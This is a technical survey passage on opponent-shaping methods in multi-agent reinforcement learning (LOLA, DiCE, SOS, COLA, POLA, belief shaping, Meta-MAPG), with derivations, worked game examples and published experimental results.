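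Agent 1's parameters affect both factors of the product: the step that agent 2 takes, and how much that step is worth to agent 1. The product rule therefore gives three terms:

$$\nabla_1J^1\;+\;(\nabla_1\nabla_2J^1)\,\Delta\theta^2\;+\;\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2J^2)\,\nabla_2J^1.$$

A naive learner follows only its own gradient, $\nabla_1J^1$. The anticipation term, which contains $\Delta\theta^2$, corrects that gradient for the co-player's next update, and the two together make up policy prediction. LOLA adds the shaping term, which contains $J^2$. The shaping term's matrix of mixed second derivatives measures how each of agent 1's parameters changes the direction in which agent 2 learns, and $\nabla_2J^1$ measures how such changes affect $J^1$.

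In the $xy$ game, agent 1 receives $xy$ and agent 2 receives $-xy$. At $(2,\,1.5)$ with a step of 0.5, agent 1's own gradient is 1.5. Agent 2 is about to lower $y$ by 1, so the anticipation term is -1. Each unit of $x$ makes agent 2 lower $y$ by a further 0.5, and each unit of $y$ raises agent 1's payoff by 2, so the shaping term is also -1. The three terms sum to -0.5, the slope found earlier for an agent that accounts for its influence on the co-player.

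Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term from this derivative to isolate the shaping of the co-player's learning, and left the effect of including it to future work. Their rule gives $1.5-1=+0.5$ here, so agent 1 still raises $x$. Policy prediction also gives $+0.5$, because the anticipation and shaping terms happen to be equal in this game.

The prisoner's dilemma separates the two rules. Consider two moves only. Agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$, and one round later agent 1 cooperates with probability $a$ if agent 2 cooperated and $b$ if it defected. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so

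$$J^1=2q-\gamma\,[qa+(1-q)b],\qquad J^2=-q+2\gamma\,[qa+(1-q)b].$$

With $\gamma=0.96$ and all three probabilities at 0.5, agent 1's own gradient is $-0.48$ for both $a$ and $b$. Agent 2's slope is $2\gamma(a-b)-1$, which rises with $a$ and falls with $b$, and agent 1 gains 2 for each unit of $q$. The shaping term is therefore $+3.84\eta$ for $a$ and $-3.84\eta$ for $b$. With $\eta=0.25$, the published rule gives slopes of $+0.48$ for $a$ and $-1.44$ for $b$, so agent 1 starts to reciprocate. If $\eta$ is below 0.125, the shaping term is too weak and both $a$ and $b$ fall. This example shows why one agent moves towards reciprocity, but Meulemans and colleagues later explained why two LOLA agents cooperate.

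### Estimating the shaping term from play

The mixed derivatives are available exactly in small games. Elsewhere the agents must estimate them from episodes. Applying the log-derivative identity once for each agent gives

$$\nabla_1\nabla_2J^2=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^2_t\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a^1_l\mid s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_2\log\pi^2(a^2_l\mid s_l)\Big)^{\!\top}\Big].$$

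The formula multiplies each of agent 2's rewards by the scores of all the actions, by both agents, that could have influenced it. Prajapat and colleagues later used the same kind of formula in their competitive method. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes. The LOLA update also multiplies this matrix by an estimate of $\nabla_2J^1$. The product of two estimates that are correct on average is also correct on average only if they are uncorrelated, for instance if they come from separate episodes.

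The formula requires agent 2's rewards and parameters. A rival would not normally reveal its parameters, so Foerster and colleagues also tried opponent modelling. Agent 1 fits a model of agent 2's policy to agent 2's observed actions by maximum likelihood, then uses the fitted parameters in place of the true ones. The two sets of parameters can differ even if the model imitates agent 2 perfectly, because reordering a neural network's hidden units changes its weights but not its behaviour.

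The shaping term can also disappear when software computes the derivatives automatically. Programmers usually write an expression whose derivative is the policy gradient estimate, such as the return times the log-probabilities, $R^2(\log\pi^1+\log\pi^2)$. Differentiating it with respect to $\theta^2$ gives the correct $R^2\,\nabla_2\log\pi^2$, but differentiating that result with respect to $\theta^1$ gives zero, because agent 2's log-probability does not contain $\theta^1$.

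DiCE, the "infinitely differentiable Monte Carlo estimator" of 2018, repairs this with a factor that always equals 1. Let $\tau$ be the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions that could have influenced a reward, and let $\bot$ instruct the software to treat what follows as a constant. DiCE multiplies the reward by

$$\exp(\tau-\bot\tau).$$

The exponent is zero, so the reward keeps its value. But each differentiation brings down another factor of $\nabla\tau$, and differentiating once for each agent produces the product of scores in the formula above. The derivatives are correct to any order, so an agent can also look several of the co-player's learning steps ahead.

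The opening example, with payoffs of 3 and 1, shows the size of the error. The agent's expected reward is $1+2p$, whose second derivative with respect to the log-odds is zero at $p=0.5$. Differentiating the usual expression twice gives -0.5 on average. DiCE adds the missing average of reward times squared score, $2\times0.25=0.5$, which brings the total to zero. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that an agent that uses DiCE for LOLA also recovers the anticipation term.

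### The experiments of 2017

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents with memory-one policies 50 times in each of two repeated games. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent -1 per round and mutual defection gives each -2. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both agents to play each side half the time.

| | Naive, exact gradients | LOLA, exact | Naive, sampled | LOLA, sampled |
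|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: reward per round | -1.98 | -1.06 | -1.98 | -1.17 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: match with tit-for-tat | 20.8% | 81.0% | 20.0% | 66.4% |
| Matching pennies: match with equilibrium | 0% | 98.8% | 13.2% | 93.2% |
| Matching pennies: standard deviation of reward | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The naive learners' 20.8% cannot mean that a fifth of the pairs cooperated, since their average reward would then have been about -1.8. The measure probably counts partial resemblance, so the rewards are the better guide. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the exact version in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and got similar rewards, -1.04 for LOLA and -1.98 for naive learners.

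Foerster and colleagues also paired different learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners earned -1.99 each, and two LOLA agents earned -1.04 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned -1.28 and the naive learner -1.54. Against either type of co-player, an agent therefore earns more by using LOLA than by learning naively. A second-order agent, which expects its co-player to use LOLA, earned -1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the -1.04 that a LOLA agent earned against the same opponent. This suggested that agents had no incentive to keep moving to higher-order derivatives. Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary searching beyond small gradient steps might still find a way to exploit LOLA.

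The Coin Game tested the sampled version with recurrent neural networks. A red and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, so the pair averaged zero points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, which gave the pair about 0.6 points per coin out of a possible 1. With opponent modelling, the share was about 60%, or about 0.2 points per coin.

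### Arrogant steps and Stable Opponent Shaping

LOLA came without a convergence guarantee, and Letcher and colleagues found a simple game in which it goes wrong. Two riders on a tandem face opposite directions and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces do not cancel:

$$J^1=2x-(x+y)^2,\qquad J^2=2y-(x+y)^2.$$

Every point with $x+y=1$ is an equilibrium, and the riders' average reward there is 0. At such a point the own gradient and the anticipation term are zero, but the shaping term is not. With a step of 0.1, each extra unit of $x$ would make agent 2 reduce its next step by 0.2, and each unit decrease in $y$ raises agent 1's reward by 2, so the shaping term gives agent 1 a slope of $+0.4$. Each agent pedals harder because it expects the other to ease off, so neither eases off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

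With the full derivative, the riders settle at $x+y=4/3$ and average $-4/9$, the loss that Letcher and colleagues measured over 300 runs. The published rule drops the anticipation term, but the riders still lose, settling at $x+y=1.25$ with an average of about $-0.31$. With steps of 0.25 or more, the full derivative has no stable resting point.

Policy prediction, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead, has no shaping term, so agents at an equilibrium stay there. Without that term, though, agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues' own method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), adds a fraction $p$ of the shaping term to LookAhead and recalculates $p$ at every step. It reduces $p$ whenever the shaping term would turn the joint update against LookAhead's direction. When the length of the agents' combined own gradient falls below a threshold, SOS also caps $p$ at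 the square of that length, so shaping fades out near an equilibrium.

Their theorems concern stable fixed points, where every agent's own gradient is zero and, to first order, the combined gradient never points outwards after a small displacement. This definition includes the centre of the $xy$ game and excludes the saddle points that Mazumdar and colleagues found in control problems. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead and SOS converge to a stable fixed point if the agents start close enough to it and take small enough steps, and that from random starts they almost surely avoid nearby saddle points. If SOS converges, it does so to a point where every agent's own gradient is zero. LOLA lacks both this property and the guarantee of local convergence to stable fixed points.

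In the tandem game, SOS reached an equilibrium in all 300 runs, although the convergence theorem does not strictly apply there because it assumes isolated equilibria and the tandem game has a line of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat, with average losses almost identical to LOLA's. LookAhead and naive learners mostly defected in the same test, so the shaping term evidently produced the reciprocity.

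The guarantee applies equally to good and bad equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low so that shaping would not fade out near a bad equilibrium. Each SOS agent's update still assumes that the co-player follows its own gradient.

### When both agents use LOLA

That expectation is false when two LOLA agents meet. Many researchers suspected that this inconsistency caused the arrogant steps. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested the suspicion by defining what a consistent pair of learners would be. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the changes that the agents make to their parameters, as functions of both agents' current parameters. The pair is consistent if each change is a gradient step that correctly anticipates the other:

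$$f_1=\eta\,\nabla_1J^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2),\qquad f_2=\eta\,\nabla_2J^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2).$$

One route to such a pair is higher-order LOLA, in which a first-order agent assumes the other agent is a naive learner, a second-order agent assumes the other is first-order, and so on. Willi and colleagues prove that if this sequence and its derivatives converge, the limit is consistent. But the sequence does not always converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the updates roughly double in size with every order.

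Consistent LOLA (COLA) skips the sequence. Two neural networks represent $f_1$ and $f_2$, and training reduces the mismatch between the two sides of each equation over a range of possible policies. This needs only second derivatives. In the $xy$ game the linear solution has a closed form, which allows a comparison with the other rules at the usual point $(2,\,1.5)$:

| Rule | Agent 1's slope, step 0.5 | Squared distance multiplied by, step 0.5 | Squared distance multiplied by, step 1 |
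|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Published LOLA (same as policy prediction here) | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Full derivative | -0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Consistent | -0.33 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

At a step size of 0.5, the full derivative approaches the equilibrium fastest, but it overshoots and diverges once the step size exceeds about 0.87. Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA and SOS both diverge at every step size above 1, while the consistent linear rule converges at every step size, and faster at larger ones.

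Consistency did not eliminate arrogance, however. In the tandem game with a step of 1, one consistent solution is $f_1=f_2=1-(x+y)/2$. From an equilibrium, it makes each rider push 0.5 harder. They stop at $x+y=2$, where they average -2, so they end up worse off than at the equilibrium even though they predict each other perfectly. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent solutions are not always unique, and that in this game no linear one preserves more than one equilibrium.

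In experiments, COLA often did better than LOLA with large steps. In a one-shot ultimatum game, one player offers to split 10 dollars either 5–5 or 8–2, and the other can reject the unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. Only COLA reliably reached the fair split with a large step, while every method reached the unfair one with small steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the methods defected at a step of 0.03, which fits the minimum step in the two-move example above. At a step of 1, COLA earned close to the best joint total, though its policies only loosely resembled tit-for-tat.

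Competitive gradient descent is the update underlying the method of Prajapat and colleagues. Willi and colleagues showed that its successive approximations are higher orders of policy prediction, correcting earlier work that had described them as higher-order LOLA. The approximations have no shaping term, and agents that use competitive gradient descent defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

COLA needs the co-player's payoffs and parameters, and its networks must learn an update for every pair of policies in the chosen range. This is feasible when two agents have ten parameters between them, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Willi and colleagues left larger policies and larger groups to future work. A COLA agent also assumes that its co-player uses COLA, so it mispredicts the updates of a naive learner.

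### Same behaviour, different parameters

LOLA's update depends on how the designer parameterizes the co-player's policy. In the two-move example, agent 2's parameter was its probability $q$ of cooperating, and the shaping term prevailed once the step exceeded 0.125. If the parameter is instead the log-odds of cooperating, a small change in it changes $q$ by $q(1-q)$ times as much, which is a quarter at $q=0.5$. This factor enters the shaping term twice, once in each derivative with respect to agent 2's parameter, so the term shrinks to a sixteenth of its size and the threshold rises to 2. With a step of 0.25, agent 1 therefore learns to reciprocate when the parameter is $q$ and to defect when it is the log-odds, although the game and both policies are the same.

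Neural networks make the problem worse because their weights have no simple relation to action probabilities. With opponent modelling, the update depends on which of many equivalent networks the fitting procedure happens to find.

Proximal LOLA (POLA), which Zhao, Lu and colleagues published in 2022, removes this dependence. *LOQA* (2024) notes that the name comes from the proximal point method in optimisation. An ordinary gradient step in effect penalises the squared change in the parameters. POLA instead penalises the change in behaviour, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, for both the agent's own update and the co-player's anticipated response. Zhao, Lu and colleagues proved that if the penalised problem has a unique solution, policies that behave identically before the update also behave identically after it.

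The exact update takes a lot of computation because each candidate policy for agent 1 requires solving for agent 2's response. Practical versions approximate it and so lose part of the guarantee. In the POLA paper's experiments with neural networks and opponent modelling, POLA learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA.

Results were less favourable in Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament. Interactions were short, at 50 matches of 20 rounds each, and the LOLA and POLA agents had to model their co-players from the moves they saw. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. LOLA averaged 1.96 across its opponents and came second of nine methods, while POLA averaged 1.79 and came fifth. Against a naive learner, LOLA scored 2.90 and its co-player 2.60, which is close to mutual cooperation. POLA scored 3.75 and its co-player 1.26.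 When each method played a copy of itself, POLA scored 0.06 on a scale from the worst entrant to the best, and LOLA scored 0.43.

Invariance to how policies are parameterised evidently does not ensure cooperation with an equally capable co-player. The test was also poorly suited to showing POLA's advantage, because the policies were small tables of probabilities rather than neural networks. Lee and colleagues used a version that took up to 5,000 optimisation steps per update.

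### Shaping what a co-player believes

LOLA shapes a co-player's parameters, but an agent may also want to influence something else inside the co-player, such as its beliefs. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, published in May 2026, state the general form. Let $m_t$ be any internal state that determines how the co-player acts, and suppose it changes according to a differentiable rule $m_{t+1}=U(m_t,\theta^1,\xi_t)$, where $\xi_t$ is what the co-player observes. Then

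$$\nabla_{\theta^1}J^1(\theta^1,m_t)=\frac{\partial J^1}{\partial\theta^1}+(\nabla_{\theta^1}m_t)^\top\,\nabla_{m}J^1.$$

When $m$ is the co-player's parameters and $U$ is its gradient step, the theorem gives LOLA, and differentiating through $U$ produces the mixed second derivatives. The proof is a short application of the chain rule. The theorem is useful because it shows that a designer can choose a state with a simpler update than gradient descent on thousands of weights.

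Sane and colleagues focus on beliefs in games with hidden roles, where each player tries to work out who is on which side. An observer starts with a probability for each role and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. Suppose loyal players approve a proposal 80% of the time and spies 50%, and an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be either. If the player approves, the probability that they are a spy falls to $0.5/(0.5+0.8)\approx0.38$. If they reject, it rises to $0.5/(0.5+0.2)\approx0.71$.

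These belief updates are smooth functions of the action probabilities, so the agent can differentiate through several of them. A critic estimates the return that follows from each set of beliefs, and the agent adds the resulting gradient to an ordinary PPO update. The agent learns to conceal or reveal its role depending on the rewards. The method needs no second derivatives. Unlike LOLA, which shapes what other agents learn between updates, it shapes what observers infer within an episode.

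The belief gradient holds the observed actions fixed, so it omits part of the effect. If spies approve slightly more often, they take the reassuring action more often, which lowers the average suspicion they face at a rate of 0.33. Observers who know about the change also find approvals less reassuring and rejections less suspicious. These two shifts nearly cancel, and together raise average suspicion at a rate of 0.03. The belief gradient includes only this increase, so following it alone would make the spy approve less often. The ordinary policy gradient supplies the 0.33 decrease.

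The agent must also guess what each observer sees. Sane and colleagues prove that if each guess changes the log-probability of an action by at most $\epsilon$, the estimated beliefs after $k$ steps are off by at most $2k\epsilon$ in total. Their bound on the gradient error also grows with $k$, and grows sharply when an observer is nearly certain of a role. Looking further ahead therefore helps only if the agent models its observers well.

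They tested the method in three games. Avalon is a five-player game in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. In Rescue-the-General, six agents on a grid fight over a general whom one side wants to rescue and another to kill. The third is a version of the Coin Game with one shaping agent and three observers. The comparisons were PPO without shaping and Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), which pays the agent a fixed bonus for misleading others. The means and standard errors were:

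| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Coin Game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | -4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | -5.31 ± 0.29 |
| Belief shaping, 1 step | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | -5.00 ± 0.25 |
| Belief shaping, 3 steps | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | -5.01 ± 0.20 |
| Belief shaping, 5 steps | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | -4.23 ± 0.85 |
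| 1 step, separate model of each observer | 0.557 ± 0.048 | not tested | not tested |
| 3 steps, separate model of each observer | 0.507 ± 0.012 | not tested | not tested |

Only the two Avalon results that used a separate model of each observer beat PPO by clearly more than the sampling error. A spy in Avalon has to deceive the loyal players while coordinating with the other spy, so a single shared model of all observers loses information. In Rescue-the-General, performance collapsed at five steps, which is consistent with the error bound. Observations in that game are images, which are harder to guess from another agent's viewpoint.

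Sane and colleagues did not run LOLA or any other method that shapes parameters, because they judged that differentiating through large shared networks would take too much computation. Their results therefore do not show whether shaping beliefs works better than shaping parameters. The agents trained alongside the opponents they faced in the tests, so their win rates against unfamiliar opponents remain unknown.

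## The meta-multiagent policy gradient theorem, 2018–2022

A LOLA agent anticipates its co-player's next update but treats its own policy as fixed. In practice the agent keeps learning too, so its current policy affects its later returns by influencing both its own future policies and what its co-players learn. A 2021 theorem includes both effects in one gradient over several rounds of learning, extending an earlier theorem that covers only the agent's own learning.

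### Learning a good starting point

Meta-learning means training a system to learn well. One common form searches for starting parameters from which a few gradient steps lead to a good policy. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017; presented at a conference in 2018) applied this idea to environments that change while the agent is learning.

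The agent starts with parameters $\theta_0$, plays $K$ episodes $\tau_0$, updates to $\theta_1$ by policy gradient, and plays again in the next version of the environment. The aim is to find the $\theta_0$ that gives the highest expected return in these later episodes, $\tau_1$. Write $\log\pi(\tau\mid\theta)$ for the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions in $\tau$. The meta-policy gradient theorem (Meta-PG) is then

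$$\nabla_{\theta_0}\mathbb{E}[G(\tau_1)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau_1)\Big(\nabla_{\theta_0}\log\pi(\tau_1\mid\theta_1)+\sum_{k=1}^K\nabla_{\theta_0}\log\pi(\tau_0^k\mid\theta_0)\Big)\Big].$$

The proof applies the log-derivative identity to the joint probability of the early and late episodes. The sum over the early episodes appears because $\theta_0$ affects which experience the agent learns from. MAML, the best-known earlier method of this type, left that sum out. The other term requires the chain rule, because $\theta_1$ depends on $\theta_0$:

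$$\nabla_{\theta_0}\log\pi(\tau_1\mid\theta_1)=\Big(\frac{d\theta_1}{d\theta_0}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi(\tau_1\mid\theta_1).$$

The matrix $d\theta_1/d\theta_0$ contains second derivatives of the return because the update is itself a gradient. In the earlier example with payoffs of 3 and 1, the expected reward is $1+2p$. At $p=0.1$, its gradient with respect to the log-odds is 0.18. An exact gradient step of size 1 raises $p$ to about 0.117, where the gradient is 0.207. Raising the starting log-odds slightly also makes the step larger, at a rate of 0.144 per unit, so $d\theta_1/d\theta_0=1.144$ and the gradient that accounts for learning is $1.144\times0.207\approx0.237$.

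Al-Shedivat and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated six-legged robot that gradually lost the use of two legs over seven episodes. They trained on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of legs and tested on the other three. The meta-learned policy was worse than the alternatives in the first episode but much better in the sixth and seventh.

Their other environment, RoboSumo, has two legged robots trying to push each other out of a ring. The researchers trained the opponents in advance against copies of themselves and saved a version after every iteration. In each round of the test, the agent faced the next saved version. With three episodes per round, the meta-learners usually raised their win rate within about 100 episodes, while the other methods often got worse. With more than 50 episodes per round, agents that continued training with PPO also learned to compete, and meta-learning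 no longer had a clear advantage.

In a further experiment, 105 agents adapted while playing each other, and the meta-learners had the highest skill ratings within each type of robot and policy. But computing second derivatives slowed training about tenfold, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues did not expect the method to work when rewards are rare.

### The theorem of 2021

The saved RoboSumo opponents changed from round to round in the same way whatever the agent did, whereas a real co-player learns from the episodes it plays with the agent. Kim and colleagues therefore extended the theorem in 2021 to a chain of joint policies, in which all agents play, update, and play again. They named the result the meta-multiagent policy gradient theorem, or Meta-MAPG.

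Let $\tau_m$ be the episodes that the agents play after $m$ updates, with joint parameters $\theta_m$. The probability of the entire record is a product:

$$p(\tau_0\mid\theta_0)\,p(\tau_1\mid\theta_1)\cdots p(\tau_{\ell+1}\mid\theta_{\ell+1}).$$

Each factor is itself a product of the environment's probabilities, agent $i$'s action probabilities and its co-players' action probabilities. Taking logarithms gives a sum, and the environment's terms disappear on differentiation, as they do for a single agent. The co-players' terms remain, because their later parameters $\theta_m^{-i}$ depend on $\theta_0^i$. Only their starting parameters do not. With every gradient taken with respect to $\theta_0^i$, the result is

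$$\nabla V^i_{\ell+1}=\mathbb{E}\Big[G^i(\tau_{\ell+1})\Big(\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi^i(\tau_0\mid\theta^i_0)}_{\text{current policy}}+\underbrace{\sum_{m=1}^{\ell+1}\nabla\log\pi^i(\tau_m\mid\theta^i_m)}_{\text{own learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{m=1}^{\ell+1}\nabla\log\pi^{-i}(\tau_m\mid\theta^{-i}_m)}_{\text{peer learning}}\Big)\Big],$$

where $V^i_{\ell+1}$ is agent $i$'s expected return after $\ell+1$ updates. Kim and colleagues prove the theorem through action values, applying the product rule and then unrolling the derivative of the value function. Their objective adds up $V^i_1$ to $V^i_L$ for a chain of $L$ updates and averages over the co-players' possible starting policies. It does not include the return from the first episodes, $\tau_0$, so an agent can sacrifice reward there without any penalty.

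The current-policy term is the ordinary score, but the later return multiplies it. The own-learning term follows the effect of $\theta_0^i$ on the agent's later policies, as in Meta-PG. The peer-learning term follows its effect on what the co-players learn. If every agent takes exact gradient steps of size $\alpha$, then for one update and one co-player the theorem becomes

$$\nabla V^i_1=\big(I+\alpha\,\nabla_i\nabla_iJ^i\big)\,\nabla_iJ^i(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\big(\nabla_i\nabla_{-i}J^{-i}\big)\,\nabla_{-i}J^i(\theta_1),$$

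where $I$ is the identity matrix and the second derivatives are those at $\theta_0$. The last product has the same form as LOLA's shaping term, but here it follows from the product rule without approximation. The theorem also evaluates the gradients after both agents have updated.

### When the peer-learning term disappears

Meta-PG is the special case in which the co-players' later parameters do not depend on $\theta_0^i$. This holds if the co-players do not learn, or if they learn from experience that does not involve the agent, as the saved RoboSumo opponents did. It also holds if the agent's policy does not change the direction in which they learn, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, Meta-PG leaves out part of the gradient.

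How the effect divides among the three terms also depends on how the co-players learn. If they take exact gradient steps, their updated parameters do not depend on what happens in $\tau_0$, so the current-policy term averages to zero and the agent's whole influence on them appears in the peer-learning term.

If a co-player instead learns from sampled episodes, its update multiplies its own return by its own score, and neither factor contains $\theta_0^i$ once the episodes are sampled. The peer-learning term is then zero, and the agent's influence appears in the current-policy term, which pairs the agent's early actions with later returns. Meta-PG also contains this term, so in principle it can learn to influence such a co-player, although the signal may be hard to separate from the noise.

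Kim and colleagues define the update by the exact expected gradient, and their software estimates the update's derivatives with DiCE. If a co-player learns from samples, a program that adds this estimate to the early scores weighted by later returns counts the influence on that co-player twice, to first order in the step size.

### One update in the xy game

In the $xy$ game, one ordinary gradient step of size 0.5 by both agents takes them from $(2,\,1.5)$ to $x_1=2.75$ and $y_1=0.5$, where agent 1 receives 1.375. Raising $x_0$ by one unit raises $x_1$ by one unit and lowers $y_1$ by 0.5. The effect on agent 1's payoff after the update is therefore

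$$\underbrace{1\times y_1}_{\text{own learning: }0.5}+\underbrace{(-0.5)\times x_1}_{\text{peer learning: }-1.375}=-0.875.$$

Meta-PG keeps only the 0.5, so it raises $x_0$ when the agent should lower it. LOLA's full derivative gives -0.5 at the same point, which has the right sign but a different size because it leaves out agent 1's own update.

If agent 2 always starts at 1.5 and agent 1 keeps training its starting number, the two gradients lead to different places:

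| Gradient | Where training stops | Agent 1's payoff after the update |
|---|---|---|
| No training | $x_0=2$ | 1.375 |
| Meta-PG | $x_0=3$ | 0 |
| Meta-MAPG | $x_0=1.125$ | about 1.76 |

Meta-PG stops at $x_0=3$ because agent 2 then moves exactly to zero, which makes both the gradient and agent 1's payoff zero. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with a step of 0.75 and opponents that started at random between -1 and 1. Meta-PG's performance got worse during training, while Meta-MAPG converged to a winning strategy.

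### The experiments of 2021

In the larger experiments, an agent first trained its starting policy against many co-players. It then met an unseen co-player, and both learned by policy gradient. The comparison methods were Meta-PG, LOLA with DiCE, and REINFORCE, which does not account for either agent's learning. Kim and colleagues modified Meta-PG to start from $\theta_0$ only once per chain. The original version returned to $\theta_0$ at every update, so it had to reweight old experience at test time, which added noise.

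In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they drew co-players from 480 starting policies. Half of the range consisted of policies that cooperated more than half the time in every situation, and the other half of policies that cooperated less than half the time. Episodes lasted 150 rounds, and each chain had seven updates. The rewards summed over the seven updates, with 64 episodes per update and five runs, were:

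| Co-players in the test | Meta-PG | Meta-MAPG |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 6.13 ± 0.05 | 13.77 ± 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar | 7.60 ± 0.07 | 11.12 ± 0.33 |

Meta-MAPG was better in both tests, but its lead shrank by more than half against unfamiliar co-players. The agents trained with the other methods defected from the start, and their co-players soon learned to defect too. The Meta-MAPG agent earned more by cooperating in the first episodes, which encouraged its co-player to cooperate, and then taking advantage of it by defecting. This strategy suits an objective that ignores the first episodes and ends after seven updates. With fewer episodes per update, the co-player's learning became noisier and harder to influence. All the methods earned less, but Meta-MAPG still did best.

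In rock-paper-scissors, the other methods won the early games by exploiting the opponent's initial preference, such as one for scissors. The opponent then moved towards playing each option a third of the time, which cannot be exploited. The Meta-MAPG agent lost slightly in the first two sets of episodes and won more in the later ones. With three and four players, it still beat Meta-PG, but both earned less because the agent had more co-players to influence and more of them moved towards balanced play at once.

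Kim and colleagues also trained two versions of the method, each without one of the learning terms. Without the peer-learning term, the agent could not exploit its co-player's learning, and without the own-learning term, it could not adapt its policy effectively to what the co-player was about to learn. The full method clearly beat both.

The cooperative test used a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, in which one agent controlled the three back-leg joints and the other controlled the three front-leg joints. The teammate had already learned to run left, but both agents were now rewarded for running right. Meta-MAPG did about as well as Meta-PG, and both beat the two methods without meta-learning. Kim and colleagues explain that a teammate with the same reward already changes its policy in ways that help the agent, so the agent gains little from shaping the teammate's learning.

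They had also tried RoboSumo but could not reproduce the 2017 results with the default reward settings, because training was very sensitive to how the parts of the reward were weighted. There is therefore no direct comparison on the task Meta-PG was designed for.

### What the method requires

To calculate the peer-learning term during training, the agent needs its co-players' parameters. Kim and colleagues tested a version that estimates these parameters from observed actions, as LOLA does with opponent modelling. It did better than Meta-PG but worse than the version with true parameters. After training, the agent needs neither the true parameters nor estimates of them, since it adapts with an ordinary policy gradient from its own observations and rewards.

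*Meta-Value Learning* (2023), a later method with the same requirement, argues that the requirement is not necessarily unrealistic, since a designer can train policies in simulation and deploy them without further learning. It also notes that a network that takes a policy as its input must process all of that policy's parameters, which is very hard when the policy is a neural network.

According to *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), most methods for shaping co-players, including Meta-MAPG, assume full access to the co-player's learning algorithm and rewards, and rely on higher-order derivatives that often have high variance. The gradient-based method of Meulemans and colleagues does not need higher-order derivatives or access to the co-player's policy or learning rule.

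Chains must also stay short, at seven updates in the repeated games and two in HalfCheetah. In the $xy$ game with a step of 0.5, the effect of $x_0$ on the pair of numbers grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.25}$ at each update, so it is about 2.2 times as large after seven updates and about 265 times as large after 50. Lee and colleagues describe a general problem in which learning amplifies small changes, so gradients through many updates can explode, and this is worse when the updates include a co-player's learning.

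A short chain can also give the wrong direction. Suppose again that both agents start at $(2,\,1.5)$ and take ordinary gradient steps of 0.5. The effect of $x_0$ on agent 1's payoffs, to two decimal places, depends on how many updates the chain has:

| Updates in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the payoff after the last update | -0.88 | -3.66 | -4.12 | -0.46 | 5.74 | 9.33 |
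| Effect on the sum of payoffs | -0.88 | -4.53 | -8.65 | -9.11 | -3.37 | 5.96 |

The agent should lower $x_0$ with five updates or fewer and raise it with six. The agents circle the equilibrium, so a change that helps early hurts later, and no particular number of updates is a natural stopping point.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Meta-MAPG began as a way to adapt quickly to a new co-player. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues instead use its gradient as the learning rule and study which equilibrium the agents reach (*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, May 2026). They write the update as the ordinary policy gradient plus an own-learning correction and a peer-learning correction.

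When every agent's own gradient is zero, exact gradient steps leave the policies unchanged. The own-learning correction is also zero, because it is proportional to the agent's own gradient. But the peer-learning correction contains $\nabla_{-i}J^i$, the effect of the co-player's policy on the agent's return, which need not be zero. A constant peer-learning correction therefore moves the points where learning stops away from the game's equilibria, as LOLA's shaping term did with the tandem riders.

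With two players, $\nabla_{-i}J^i$ is zero at such a point in shared-reward games, where it equals the co-player's own gradient, and in zero-sum games, where it is the negative of that gradient. The correction can still move the agents at an equilibrium only in games between these extremes. This is consistent with its small effect in HalfCheetah, although the agents there were still far from any stationary point.

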